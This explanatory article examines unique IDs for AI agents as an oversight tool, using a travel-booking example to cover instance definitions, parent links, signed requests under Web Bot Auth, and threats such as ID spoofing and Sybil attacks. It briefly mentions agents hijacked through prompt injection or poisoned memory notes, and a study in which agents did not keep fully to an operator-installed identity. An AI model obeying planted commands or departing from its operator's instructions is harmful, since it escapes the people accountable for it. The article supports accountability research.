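# Unique identifiers for AI agents as a governance tool

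## What an agent ID is and what it is for

An agent ID is a unique identifier for one running copy of an AI agent, together with information about that copy, such as which company runs it and which model it uses. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in the world (sending messages, buying things, running code) with little step-by-step human direction. Most agents have no identifier of this kind, but researchers have proposed them since 2023, and several governments and cloud companies are now working on their own versions. The idea borrows from older schemes such as aircraft tail numbers and car licence plates, which let anyone who has a problem with a particular aircraft or car find its record and the people responsible for it.

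### A booking agent with a fault

Suppose a travel company offers its customers an AI agent that books trips. The company pays an AI firm for access to the underlying language model, which runs on the firm's servers. When a customer asks for a week in Lisbon, the agent starts three copies of itself, one to find flights, one to find a hotel and one to arrange a car. Then the hotel copy develops a fault and sends one hotel's booking service the same availability request hundreds of times a minute, until the service slows down for every guest trying to book.

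The literature has standard names for the parties in this example. The AI firm is a *developer*, an organisation that built the model or the system around it. It is also the *model host*, because the model runs on its servers and it logs each call. The travel company is the *deployer*, because it runs the system for users, and it is also a developer if it wrote the software that turns the model into a booking agent. The customer is the *user*, on whose behalf the agent acts. The hotel is a *counterparty*, which means any person, service or other agent that the agent deals with.

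Each running copy is an *instance*. An instance corresponds roughly to one user and one history of interaction, like a single chat session, though some cases are harder. A *sub-agent* is an instance that another instance has started to do part of its task. The Lisbon trip therefore involves four instances, three of which work properly.

### What the hotel can see today

For each request, the hotel's web server logs the IP address (the numerical address the request arrived from), the time, the technical settings with which the visitor opened an encrypted connection, and a set of headers. One header is the user-agent string, a line of text that names the visitor's browser or program. If the booking page runs a suitable script, the hotel can also log mouse movements, scrolling and typing.

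Two experiments from 2026 suggest how well this evidence can identify a visitor. For *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a website with five small interactive tasks and sent six agents to it: AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and the computer-using agents of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Human visitors and three conventional web crawlers did the same tasks. A simple classifier that combined timing, connection settings, headers and on-page behaviour identified the type of visitor correctly every time. Claude and Gemini had almost identical network configurations, and only their mouse and keyboard events distinguished them. The evidence takes time to accumulate, though, and after three requests the classifier's F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, was only a little above 60%.

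In *FP-Agent*, Wang (2026) ran seven browsing agents through flight booking, online shopping and a discussion forum. The browser's technical details did little to distinguish agents that used the same browser, but differences in typing, scrolling and mouse movement separated the agents from people and from one another. Wang's classifier detected all seven agents, while the bot detection of Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from unwanted traffic, detected one.

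Both are controlled studies of a handful of products, and their methods identify only the product. With a good classifier, the hotel might learn that its troublesome visitor runs on, say, Browser Use, a freely available framework that many companies could have built on. It would not learn the name of the travel company or the customer, or that the same customer has another sub-agent buying flights at that moment.

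Agent makers volunteer little identifying information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found that most do not, by default, disclose to third parties that they are AI. The makers of seven agents publish stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that a website can check visitors against. Six agents produce traffic that looks like an ordinary Chrome browser's. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, attaches a cryptographic signature to its requests. Without a signature or a published IP range to check it against, the name in a request header is weak evidence of who sent the request, since any attacker can copy it.

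### Knowing that it is an AI, and knowing which one

Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that a person who has been told this may still not know that the particular system is unusually easy to hijack, or who to hold responsible if it does harm.

The hotel needs a way to identify the faulty instance and reach somebody responsible for it. Labeling every request "AI" would barely help, since staff could already guess that from the rate at which the requests arrive. The product's name would help only a little more, because instances of one product can behave quite differently. Users give them different instructions, and an attacker may hijack one by planting commands in a text that it reads (prompt injection). An instance can also malfunction while the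 others work normally, as happened here.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues compared their proposed IDs with nine identifiers already used on the internet and found that none of the nine identifies an instance. The table below applies the most relevant of the nine to the hotel's problem and adds IP addresses.

| Existing mark | What it picks out | What the hotel would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| API key or token (a code that a program presents to use a service) | A user or device, at one service | Any link to the agent's activity elsewhere, or from the sub-agent to the agent that started it |
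| User account | The account holder | Which of the holder's agents sent the request |
| IP address | A point of connection to the internet | A stable link to one agent, since addresses change and several users can share one |
| Watermark | Content that an AI produced | Which AI system produced it |
| CAPTCHA (a test meant to stop bots) | The presence of a non-human visitor | Any identity for that visitor |
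| System card (a developer's published description of a system) | The system as a whole | Which running copy is at fault |

API keys come closest to agent IDs. If the travel company books rooms through a software interface, it holds a key, and the hotel can tell from the key whom to call. That may well be enough in a small dispute with a responsive company. But the agents of all the company's customers would probably share the key, so the hotel could block the faulty sub-agent only by blocking them all. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, add that keys and login tokens each belong to a single service. A second hotel that suffers the same flood has no way to find out that the same agent is behind it. And an agent that uses the public booking page, as a human guest would, may need no key at all.

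### What goes into an ID

An agent ID has an *identifier*, which is a unique string that refers to one instance, and *attributes*, which are any pieces of information that the ID contains or links to. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest a simple form of identifier, with one code for the system and a second for the instance. All of the travel company's booking agents would then share the first code but have different second codes.

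Attributes can describe very different things:

- the instance's behaviour, such as earlier incidents;
- its properties, such as the results of safety tests;
- its context, such as the standing instructions that the deployer has given it;
- its relations to other instances, such as which agent started it.

Attributes also vary in scope. An incident record might cover one instance, everything its user has run, or every copy of the system. For a first version, *IDs for AI Systems* proposes only three attributes: a system card, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of the instances that started the current one or that it has started. In the Lisbon example, the last of these would connect the hotel sub-agent to the agent the customer is talking to. The accuracy of the attributes depends on the people who maintain them. According to the paper, as of April 2024 OpenAI had released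 several new versions of its GPT-4 model without updating the system card.

A *register*, a record that links identifiers to deployers and users, can hold the customer's name so that the ID need not include it. AI Frontiers, a newsletter, describes a design from a workshop in which a third party keeps the register and the identifier works like a licence plate. It means little to a passer-by, but someone with good reason to ask can have it traced to a legally responsible person.

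### Keys, signatures and certificates

A string of characters is easy to invent or copy, so an ID needs a way to be verified. Most proposals use the cryptography that already secures the web, and three of its concepts come up repeatedly.

A *public key* is one half of a pair of codes that a computer generates together. The owner publishes this half and keeps the other, the private key, secret. The owner can use the private key to compute a short string, called a *digital signature*, from any message. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature. The check succeeds only if the signature was made with the matching private key and the message has not changed since. Nobody knows a practical way for today's computers to work out a properly chosen private key from the public one.

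This still doesn't establish whose key it is. A *certificate* is a statement that a given public key belongs to a given name, signed by an organisation the reader already trusts. When a web browser opens a secure page, it checks that the site holds the private key matching the certificate for its address, and warns the user if the check fails.

In the example, the travel company would sign an ID for each sub-agent it runs. The hotel's server would automatically obtain the company's public key, confirm from a certificate that the key belongs to the company, and check the signature, all in a fraction of a second. A valid signature would show that the travel company issued the ID and that nobody had altered it on the way, but not that the statements in the ID are true. The signature alone also wouldn't show that the agent presenting the ID is the one the company issued it for, because a thief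 could attach a stolen copy to their own agent. Chan, Kolt and colleagues call this instance spoofing, and treat it as a different threat from forging an ID in somebody else's name.

### How the proposal developed

OpenAI's 2023 paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* contains an early version of the idea. If someone uses an agent to cheat a third party, the user won't prevent the harm and the deployer may not either, but the user may be deterred if the victim can trace the agent back to them. OpenAI therefore suggested giving each agent instance a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, with information about the user behind it. Identification would stay optional in many circumstances, to limit surveillance, but banks and other third parties could require it before a transaction involving money or private data. The company asked whether the organisations that issue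 web certificates could also provide agent identification. It also acknowledged a gap that later schemes share: a person whose computer is hit by an attack that an agent helped to write never interacts with the agent, and so cannot ask for its ID.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, January 2024) treated identifiers as one of three ways to find out where agents are used and by whom, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. The identifiers would show "whether and which" agents take part in an interaction. The paper left open whether an identifier should point to a particular agent or only indicate that some agent was involved. *IDs for AI Systems* (June 2024) proposed identifying individual instances. It cautiously recommended limited experiments, especially where agents move large sums or contact people, and held that services should continue to admit agents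 without an ID.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) treated the agent ID as one component among several, separating three tasks that earlier papers had tended to combine. Identity binding links an agent to a legally recognised person or company, certification provides assurance about how the agent behaves, and the agent ID holds both kinds of information for a counterparty to see. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) focused on permission. In its proposal, the user creates a digital authorisation for a specific agent, which can include an identifier for the instance and a list of what it may do. The service verifies this authorisation before letting the agent in.

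By 2026 the idea had appeared in documents with official backing. In May of that year, Singapore convened an international scientific meeting on AI safety. The resulting consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and its companion study lists ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One is "traceable identity", under which agents should have unique, verifiable identifiers and credentials that are narrow in scope, expire after a set time and cannot pass from one agent to another. Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud already offer identity management products for agents, though mainly to control what a business's own agents may access. That is a narrower problem than the hotel's, because the hotel has to deal with an agent from a company it may never have heard of.

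### Three functions, three tests

Under the Singapore principle, identifiers have three functions: letting counterparties verify whom they are dealing with, attributing actions to an agent after the fact, and supporting intervention when something goes wrong. An ID scheme can be tested against each function, and the hotel's case shows what it would need to do to pass.

When the sub-agent first contacts the hotel, and before the hotel's server does any work for it, the hotel should be able to verify that the ID is genuine and that the travel company stands behind the sub-agent. The hotel could then set a stricter limit on automated requests that arrive without an ID. A scheme fails at this step if an attacker can easily forge or borrow an ID.

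Attribution may come weeks later, when the hotel finds the same identifier next to thousands of requests in its logs. The hotel sends the identifier to the travel company, which looks up the sub-agent, the agent that started it and the customer. How much this improves on present methods is debatable. In a comparable scenario about fraudulent phone calls, Chan, Kolt and colleagues accept that the police could instead trace IP addresses through internet providers. On their conservative reading, an ID would save investigators time and effort but might not reveal anything they couldn't otherwise find.

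Intervention has to be fast and precise. The hotel should be able to refuse the faulty sub-agent while still serving the travel company's other customers, and to alert someone who can shut the sub-agent down before it moves on to the next hotel. *IDs for AI Systems* describes a similar case, in which several online services report a malfunctioning agent to its deployer, and the deployer recognises from the identifier that the reports are about the same agent. The paper also notes that a deployer may not respond.

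A scheme can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, ChatGPT Agent attaches a signature to its requests, and a hotel that checks it can be confident that a request came from OpenAI's product. But the signature identifies only the product as a whole. If one customer's session began to flood the booking service, the hotel could not use the signature alone to block that session without also blocking every other ChatGPT Agent user.

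## Deciding what counts as one agent

An ID scheme that goes beyond a product-wide signature has to define what each ID refers to. This is harder for AI agents than for aircraft, because an agent can copy itself, merge with other agents, move between computers and continue running on a different model.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an invented case set in 2030. A homeowner lets Claude speed up a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with agents built on GPT and Qwen models and with the household's Alexa. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one or more of these agents has connected the house to a defence contractor's network. The Claudes could be counted as one agent, since they began as identical copies, or as eighteen, since each had its own task and memory. Which count is useful depends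 on the investigation. Someone looking for a flaw in the model can treat them all as one, but someone trying to find out which copy approved the connection has to tell them apart.

### Five possible units

If an ID referred to a model, investigators could see whether the same model was involved in many incidents. But the AI firm in the Lisbon example sells access to its model to many companies, so the hotel could not use the ID to distinguish the travel company's agents from those of the firm's other customers.

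*IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan and colleagues, uses *system* to mean a model plus the software that runs it and gives users its functions. An ID at this level would distinguish the travel company's booking agent from a rival product built on the same model, but would not distinguish one of the company's customers from another.

IDs for user accounts would tell the customers apart, but not one customer's sub-agents. They also fail when one agent serves several people. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes organisations that run such agents without recording whose task each action belonged to.

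An instance ID isolates the hotel sub-agent, but it can obscure changes over time. If an agent has run since Monday and an attacker hijacks it on Tuesday, the same ID covers its behaviour before and after the hijacking. Chan and colleagues mention a finer unit for future use, an identifier for one instance between two points in time.

The physical machine is a poor unit for counting agents because, as Arbel and colleagues point out, a single conversation with a language model can move between chips in different parts of the world.

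Reid and colleagues ask for IDs that distinguish instances, not only agent types or models, so that investigators can tell which of several otherwise identical agents took an action. The three Lisbon sub-agents, for example, run the same model and software for the same customer, so no ID coarser than an instance ID would tell them apart.

But finer units mean many more IDs to issue and store. An instance that lasts four minutes has almost no history for a counterparty to check, which is one reason to start with incident records for whole systems and add records for single instances only if instances come to last longer. Reid and colleagues note that a flaw in an agent's design can recur in every instance. Forty complaints about forty instances may therefore have a single cause, which nobody would spot without a system-level ID.

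Some harms have no single culprit at any level. If a thousand booking agents each send a hotel one reasonable request in the same second, instance IDs identify the participants, but the fault lies in the combination of requests. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and conclude that an investigator can attribute such an outcome only to the whole set of agents.

### Why a version number only narrows the field

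Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, give a formal account of the difference between singling out an agent and describing it. Within a given setting, such as one marketplace, an attribute is an identifier if it meets two conditions:

- every agent has a value for it;
- no two agents have the same value.

A *partial identifier* is any other attribute for which at least two agents share some value.

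An identifier is only partial if several agents can share it. One example is the model hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Two agents that start from the same release have identical weights and therefore the same hash. They also have the same version tag. An owner's name is a partial identifier too, because one owner can run many agents.

Combining partial identifiers reduces the number of agents that could be responsible, but may not reduce it to one. Suppose two million running agents share a model hash, the travel company runs 5,000 of them, and four of those are working for the Lisbon customer. An investigator who knows only the model, the company and the customer can't tell which of the four was responsible.

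A version tag can be enough for some purposes, such as for the regulator Ramil and colleagues imagine, which admits only version 2.1 of a trading agent. It is much less useful for finding out who is responsible for an agent's actions. In the home network story, the agent that approved the connection gave its name as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", and nobody admits to running it. Even if the build number is genuine, many agents could share it.

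### What an instance is

Chan and colleagues define an instance by a context window and an initial user. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents it has read.

The reason for this choice is that what an agent read earlier in a session can affect what it does next. Another customer's session can affect it only if the two exchange messages or change something they both use, such as a bank account. An instance's past misbehaviour is therefore relevant to anyone about to deal with that instance. Information that holds more or less regardless of what a particular user has typed belongs at system level.

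The paper's Appendix A gives a more general definition, which replaces the context window with a history of interaction. An instance begins when somebody loads a system for a user, ready for its first input, and it includes everything that passes between them afterwards. The "user" may be a person, a group or another piece of software. The main booking agent can therefore be the initial user of its hotel sub-agent, although both act for the customer. Instances are not perfectly separate, since two running on the same chip could in principle interfere with each other through programming errors or shortcuts in the calculations.

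The identifier combines a system code and an instance code in the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. A deployer could add details such as the exact starting time, but Chan and colleagues leave them out for simplicity. Having both codes eases the trade-off between fine and coarse units, because the hotel can count complaints about a system by the first code and identify a single offending instance by the second.

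### Copies, mergers and retraining

A deployer can easily create an identifier when a user clicks "new chat". Other cases need a rule.

If a user reopens a saved session, Chan and colleagues tentatively recommend keeping the old ID. The earlier conversation is still in the context window, and any earlier incidents still help explain what the agent may do. A deployer that prefers to issue a new ID should link it to the old one.

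Regenerating an answer is different because it can split one conversation into two. Suppose the Lisbon customer asks for a second version of the itinerary and then continues both conversations, one about each version. The conversations share a beginning, but neither affects the other after that. The paper calls them branches and gives each its own ID, with a link to their common ancestor. It applies the same reasoning when someone copies a session's inputs for another person to use.

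Instances can also merge. The appendix describes hypothetical software that takes two people's separate instances, has them debate, and reports the result to both people. This composite needs a new ID because the original instances can keep running alongside it. It should also link to both of them, since a weakness in either could affect the result.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, often on a customer's own data. It can change the behaviour of every instance that uses the retrained model, so the first code should change and link to the original system. Documentation of the training data might help a counterparty, but users may expect that data to stay private. Some deployers look at the data only to detect abuse and comply with the law, and Chan and colleagues think that including it in an ID would need a stronger justification.

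### Memory and changes of model

The context-window definition leaves out long-term memory. An agent may save notes in one session and read them in the next, so a command an attacker planted in the notes can affect a session that never saw the original text. Under the rule for copied histories, a session that loads notes from ten earlier ones would get its own ID and ten ancestors, which is accurate but unwieldy. A deployer could instead keep one ID for as long as the memory lasts, but that ID would not distinguish between the sessions that share it.

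The second option is closer to how people think of a personal assistant. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes an agent that moves from a laptop to a server, gets a new model and resumes an unfinished task through different software, while its user still regards it as the same agent. On this account, the agent's identity, memory and executable code persist, while the model can be replaced.

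Chan and colleagues instead say that the system code should change whenever the underlying model does, because ChatGPT running on GPT-4 is a different system from ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. The two views serve different needs. The customer wants an agent that remembers the trip, while the hotel wants to know whether the safety tests listed in the ID still apply, which they may not after a change of model. A new first code alerts the hotel to the change, and a link to the old ID, or an unchanged second code, preserves continuity for the customer.

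*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* raises the question of whether two processes that start with the same copied memory are both the original. An ID scheme can avoid this question by treating them as branches with a common ancestor. It also doesn't require anyone to determine whether an agent has lasting goals of its own, which Arbel and colleagues call thick identity.

Relying on an agent's own answers to decide whether it is still the same agent would be unwise. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tested whether deployed agents keep to an identity their operator has installed, and found in trials across several models that agents left out some parts of it. ID issuers need a separate record of what has changed in an agent and what has stayed the same.

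### Links between parents and children

The exact boundary of an instance matters less if IDs link to their ancestors and descendants. Chan and colleagues make this point about branches. Whether the shared past counts as part of the new instance or the old one, anyone who can follow the link will find the same relevant history.

Upward links lead from a sub-agent to the agent that started it, and eventually to the session that a person opened. Downward links help when somebody has to stop a whole group. Reid and colleagues describe an operator who shuts down a supervising agent but doesn't see that the sub-agents it launched are still running. A list of the agent's descendants would show the operator what was still running.

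A user can break these links by pasting an old conversation into a new session instead of using the reload button. The new session then appears to have no history. The deployer could search the same user's sessions for similar text, but this is more invasive, and Chan and colleagues think it may be appropriate only where the stakes are high. A user can also write a program that sends questions to two of a deployer's instances and combines the answers. The deployer sees two ordinary sessions and no sign of the third system built on top of them.

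Tracing an agent across companies is difficult even when everybody is honest. If the AI firm issues an ID for its system, the travel company has to include that ID's information in its own or link to it, or the customer will never see it. An agent may also start sub-agents with several deployers, each of which then has only part of the record of which agent started which. Records may not last long enough, either. By the time the homeowner in Arbel and colleagues' story asks what happened, the Qwen agents have been gone for months, and a link to them would help only if somebody had kept their logs.

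A false ancestor link may be worse than a missing one, since a badly behaved agent could name someone else's agent as its parent. Reid and colleagues note that these links support attribution only if each log entry is reliably tied to the agent that produced it and others can verify the identifiers, conditions that digital signatures can meet.

### The Lisbon trip, written out

Suppose the travel company adopts the two-part format and gives its booking system the code `booker1`. The customer opens a session, and the main agent starts its three sub-agents. After the hotel complains, the main agent stops the hotel sub-agent and starts a replacement with an empty history. A week later the company moves to a new model, and the customer continues the old conversation on it. Real instance codes would be much longer than the ones below.

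| Instance | Identifier | Parent link |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | `booker1:a40` | None |
| Flight sub-agent | `booker1:b71` | `booker1:a40` |
| Hotel sub-agent | `booker1:c02` | `booker1:a40` |
| Car sub-agent | `booker1:d95` | `booker1:a40` |
| Replacement hotel sub-agent | `booker1:e58` | `booker1:a40` |
| Main agent on the new model | `booker2:f66` | `booker1:a40` |

The replacement gets a new code because it shares no history with the instance that failed. If the company had reloaded the faulty session instead, `c02` would have kept its identifier, and the hotel's complaint would have stayed attached to it. For the model upgrade, the company chose to issue a new second code and rely on the link for continuity.

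The next table shows what the hotel could work out from the IDs without asking the travel company for its records. The right-hand column applies if the company lets the hotel follow the links in both directions.

| Question | Without parent links | With parent links |
|---|---|---|
| Did one instance send all the requests? | Yes, they all carry `c02` | Yes |
| Does another complaint about `booker1` concern the same system? | Yes, the first code matches | Yes |
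| Is the replacement working for the same main agent as the faulty sub-agent? | Unknown | Yes, both link to `a40` |
| If the main agent gave bad instructions, which other sub-agents may have received them? | Unknown | `b71`, `d95` and `e58` |
| Does the session on the new model continue the one behind the flood? | Unknown | Yes, it links to `a40` |
| Who is the customer? | Unknown | Unknown without the register |
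| Was the main agent or the hotel sub-agent at fault? | Unknown | Unknown without the logs |

The travel company could answer some of the middle questions without links, because it could use its register to group identifiers by customer. But each group would include every agent the customer was using, even one planning an unrelated trip to Oslo, and would leave out any sub-agent that the main agent had started with another deployer.

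As the last row shows, a link records only which agent started which. The hotel sub-agent may have followed the main agent's instruction to keep checking until a room came free, or it may have been given a sensible instruction and got stuck in a loop. The IDs would be the same in both cases, so the travel company would have to read the logs of `a40` and `c02` to find out which happened.

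## Issuing an ID and proving that an action came from its holder

The code `booker1:c02` is useful to the hotel only if the hotel trusts whoever issued it, and if the requests that carry it really came from that sub-agent. Chan and colleagues list four conditions that must hold before a counterparty can rely on an ID:

- the ID arrives exactly as its author wrote it;
- the author named in the ID really did write it;
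- the ID belongs to the instance that presents it;
- the counterparty trusts the author.

An attacker can break any of the first three, and each attack has a known defence.

| Threat | What it would look like in the Lisbon example | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Someone on the network changes `c02` to `b71`, so the hotel blames the flight sub-agent | An encrypted connection, which exposes any change made on the way |
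| ID spoofing | A scammer invents an ID and puts the travel company's name on it | The company's digital signature, with a certificate that shows whose key made it |
| Instance spoofing | A scammer copies a genuine ID and attaches it to their own agent | A signature that ties the ID to one particular message |

To stop instance spoofing, the issuer has to tie the ID to what the agent sends. Chan and colleagues give the example of C2PA, a standard for attaching signed statements about origin to images and other media. In a long exchange, each signed statement could also link to the one before it.

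Cryptography cannot satisfy the fourth condition. Chan and colleagues set aside the question of whether to trust the author, but anyone who runs an ID scheme has to answer it.

### One signed request, step by step

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that lets a bot or agent sign each request it sends to a website. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general method for signing web traffic. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published that method in February 2024. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the protocol works, and the Lisbon trip can serve as an example.

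Before its agents contact anyone, the travel company generates a key pair and publishes the public key at a fixed location on its domain, `travel.example`. When the hotel sub-agent later checks whether a room is free, the company's software writes the request, selects the parts to protect and signs them with the private key. The signed request contains the following:

| Part of the request | Content |
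|---|---|
| Destination | The hotel's domain and the path of its availability page |
| `Agent-ID` | `booker1:c02` |
| `Signature-Agent` | `travel.example`, where the hotel can find the public key |
| `Signature-Input` | A list of the signed parts, the time of signing (14:05:00), the expiry time (14:06:00), a fingerprint of the key and the tag `web-bot-auth` |
| `Signature` | The signature itself |

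The three signature fields are part of the protocol, but the `Agent-ID` field is made up for this example. Web Bot Auth establishes which service sent a request, so a scheme that identifies instances has to add its own field and include it in the signature.

The only part of a request that Web Bot Auth requires the company to sign is the domain it is addressed to. If the company signed nothing else, someone who obtained the signature could, until it expired, attach it to a different request to the same hotel, such as a cancellation. Signing the path and the type of request as well prevents this. To protect the body of a request, which might hold a guest's name and dates, the agent also has to send and sign a digest (a short code calculated from the body). The protocol leaves this step optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages and sends no body.

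Someone can copy and resend even a fully signed request. The expiry time limits how long the copy will work. The draft standard recommends no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute because its servers don't check whether they have already seen a request's one-time code.

When the request arrives, the hotel's server carries out these checks:

1. It looks for the `web-bot-auth` tag and confirms that the signature has not expired.
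2. It fetches the travel company's list of public keys from a reserved path on `travel.example`, unless it has a recent copy, and finds the key that matches the fingerprint.
3. It uses that key to check the signature against the signed parts as they arrived.
4. It decides whether to answer the request, slow it down or refuse it.

The server has to store each key with the domain it came from. Otherwise a scammer whose own key the server had already stored could sign a request with that key and pass it off as coming from `travel.example`. Because the domain is the lasting identifier, the company can replace its keys and the hotel can still recognize it.

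The hotel then logs the time, the verified domain, the key's fingerprint, the instance code, the page requested and the outcome. These records let its staff find every request from `c02`. To convince someone who doesn't trust its logs, the hotel would also need to keep the signature, the signed parts of the request and a copy of the public key, since the travel company may have replaced the key by then.

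Many websites leave the checking to a company whose servers sit in front of theirs. According to Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication*, its network fetches the keys, validates the signature and labels the request as coming from a validated bot, and the website's owner decides how to handle the request. This saves the hotel work, but a hotel that receives only the label would depend on Akamai's records in a dispute.

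### Who signs today

Cloudflare published the proposal in May 2025, and the IETF approved a working group for it that October. According to the group's official page, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the authentication specification was due in April 2026 to go to the committee that approves standards. But Rijo reports that the group adopted its first document only on 1 September. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) defines the `Signature-Agent` field and the format and location of the key list, but it is still a draft, so these details may change.

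Companies began using signatures before the standard was finished. Cloudflare started letting bots verify themselves with signatures in July 2025, and in October it worked with Visa and Mastercard on schemes for agent payments that use the same method. Like ChatGPT Agent, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other companies run agents, signs its browser traffic. It uses a single key for the whole service, though Amazon plans to add keys for individual customers.

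Google is more cautious and signs only some of the requests from Google-Agent, which fetches pages at a user's request. A hotel that refused all unsigned requests would turn away some genuine Google traffic. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google advises websites to keep IP addresses, reverse DNS lookups (which find the domain name behind an address) and user-agent strings as their main checks. For now, a valid signature is a good reason to trust the name on a request, but a missing signature is only weak evidence that the name is false.

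### Proof per session, per call or per message

Web Bot Auth calls for a signature on every request, but a service could ask for proof more or less often. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe a national identity system for agents in China. They come from organisations involved in the system. They use the term *accountability surface* for the set of an agent's actions that leave a verified, stored record tied to its identity, and they distinguish four settings.

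| Setting | What the agent does | What the hotel could later show |
|---|---|---|
| No attribution | Nothing | Only its ordinary server logs |
| Per session | Proves its identity once, when it connects | That this agent opened the connection |
| Per call | Sends fresh proof with each request that needs it | That this agent made each of those requests |
| Per message | Also signs each message within the session | That this agent sent each message, and what it contained |

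If an agent proves that it holds its ID only once per session, the hotel has to assume that everything sent over the connection afterwards came from the same agent. That may be safe for a two-minute search but not for a connection that stays open all week. Requiring proof more often also lets the hotel react sooner if the issuer withdraws an ID, because the hotel finds out at the next check.

Requiring proof with every call reduces privacy. A service that does this can link all of one agent's calls over time, even if it never learns the user's name, and a court can demand the resulting records. He and colleagues acknowledge that their design has this consequence. In the Chinese system, services that need accountability check proof with each call and keep the record, while other services may accept calls without proof. The hotel could similarly accept one proof per session from agents comparing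 rooms and require a new one for each booking, where a dispute would cost more.

Frequent proof does not distinguish sub-agents that share a key. In the Chinese system, a sub-agent that uses its parent's connection software also uses its parent's key, so a signature identifies only the parent and its sub-agents as a group. He and colleagues list this as a limitation. The Lisbon example has the same weakness if the travel company signs everything with one key. The `Agent-ID` field would still contain `c02`, but the hotel would be relying on the company's software to fill it in correctly. The signature could identify `c02` only if that sub-agent had its own key, stored where the other three instances could not use it.

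### Who could issue the ID

Different issuers can vouch for different things. The table compares five of them.

| Issuer | What it vouches for | Cost of a new ID | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | This code refers to this running instance | Almost nothing | Old codes lose their meaning unless someone else has the records |
| Domain registrar | This company holds this domain | A yearly fee for the domain, and almost nothing for each agent under it | The company can move to another registrar, but may lose the name if its registration lapses |
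| Public ledger | The holder of this key controls this entry | Little or nothing | Other computers have copies of the ledger, but there may be nobody who can restore a lost key |
| Hardware-anchored register | At the top levels, a separate physical device backs this ID | One chip or security token | Another registrar takes over the agent, or a new operator restores the register from a stored copy |
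| State | A verified person or organisation is behind this agent | One identity check per person, then a registration step for each agent | Private issuers cannot easily replace it |

Chan and colleagues build their main proposal around the deployer, which is well placed to issue IDs because it runs the software. The travel company knows that `c02` started at 14:03 as a child of `a40`, and no outside registrar could know this without being told. But the company is vouching for its own agents. A dishonest company could give a misbehaving agent a new ID every few minutes, so that it always looked like a new agent with a clean record.

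Some agents also have no deployer, because people run them on their own computers. If services began to require IDs, these users would be shut out or have to switch to a commercial provider. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates to websites. They leave the details for later work.

**A domain registrar.** Under Web Bot Auth, the hotel recognises the travel company by its domain, so the domain name system already serves as a rough register of issuers. It is cheap and familiar, and it works across borders. But registering a domain is little evidence that a company is honest, and a scammer can easily buy a name that looks like a well-known one.

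Drake (2026) points out in *Agent Identity Registry System* that domain names also make poor permanent identifiers, because people lease them and a lapsed name can pass to someone else. If the travel company forgot to renew `travel.example`, a stranger could register it, publish new keys there and sign requests that the hotel would accept as the company's. The stranger would also benefit from the hotel's records of its past dealings with the company.

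A blockchain can hold a register of agents that no single organisation controls, as in ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on Ethereum. Ramil and colleagues describe a general version based on decentralised identifiers. An agent or its owner generates a key pair and derives the identifier from the public key, and the blockchain stores a document listing the agent's keys and contact points. No registrar has to approve the identifier, and whoever holds the private key controls it.

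Ramil and colleagues argue that a central registrar suits agents badly, because people can copy and retire agents very quickly, on platforms that don't trust one another and share no registrar. Open registration solves this problem but weakens the ID. Their threat model assumes that attackers can register valid identifiers at negligible cost. If the hotel blocked one identifier, its owner could return a second later with another, or with a thousand. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. A ledger entry alone also doesn't show who is responsible for the agent, so Ramil and colleagues add a separate credential that ties the agent's actions to a human.

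Drake proposes a hardware-anchored register to make new identities expensive. The proposal is an individual submission to the IETF, last revised in October 2026, and Drake intends it for experimental use. The IETF has not endorsed it.

At the two highest of the draft's five levels, each identity needs a physical device certified by its manufacturer, either a security chip in a computer or a separate token such as a smart card. A device can support only one identity, so someone who wants a thousand identities needs about a thousand devices. The lower levels allow cloud machines and ordinary software keys, but the draft doesn't claim that identities are scarce at those levels.

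The identifiers are free. Each consists of the prefix `id-` and 20 random consonants. The registry rejects any with an obvious pattern because, according to Drake, people would otherwise register identifiers in bulk and sell the attractive ones. Readable names are a separate, paid product.

Competing registrars would inspect the hardware, and a single operator would keep the central index. Drake wants only one index because the same chip could obtain an identity from each if there were several. If a registrar closed, an agent could prove control of its key and move to another registrar without changing its identifier. If the operator failed, a successor would take over using a stored copy of the data. The authority that would supervise this system does not exist yet, and the draft provides for an interim operator until it does.

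The scheme might suit a robot, or an assistant that runs on one laptop for years, but it fits the Lisbon trip poorly. The travel company's sub-agents last a few minutes and run on rented servers shared with thousands of others, so they could hardly have a chip each. The company could register them at a lower level, but then their IDs would no longer be scarce. If it used one strong identity for all of them instead, the hotel couldn't tell them apart. The central record also leaves out the operator's contact details, so the hotel would need another source to learn whom to call.

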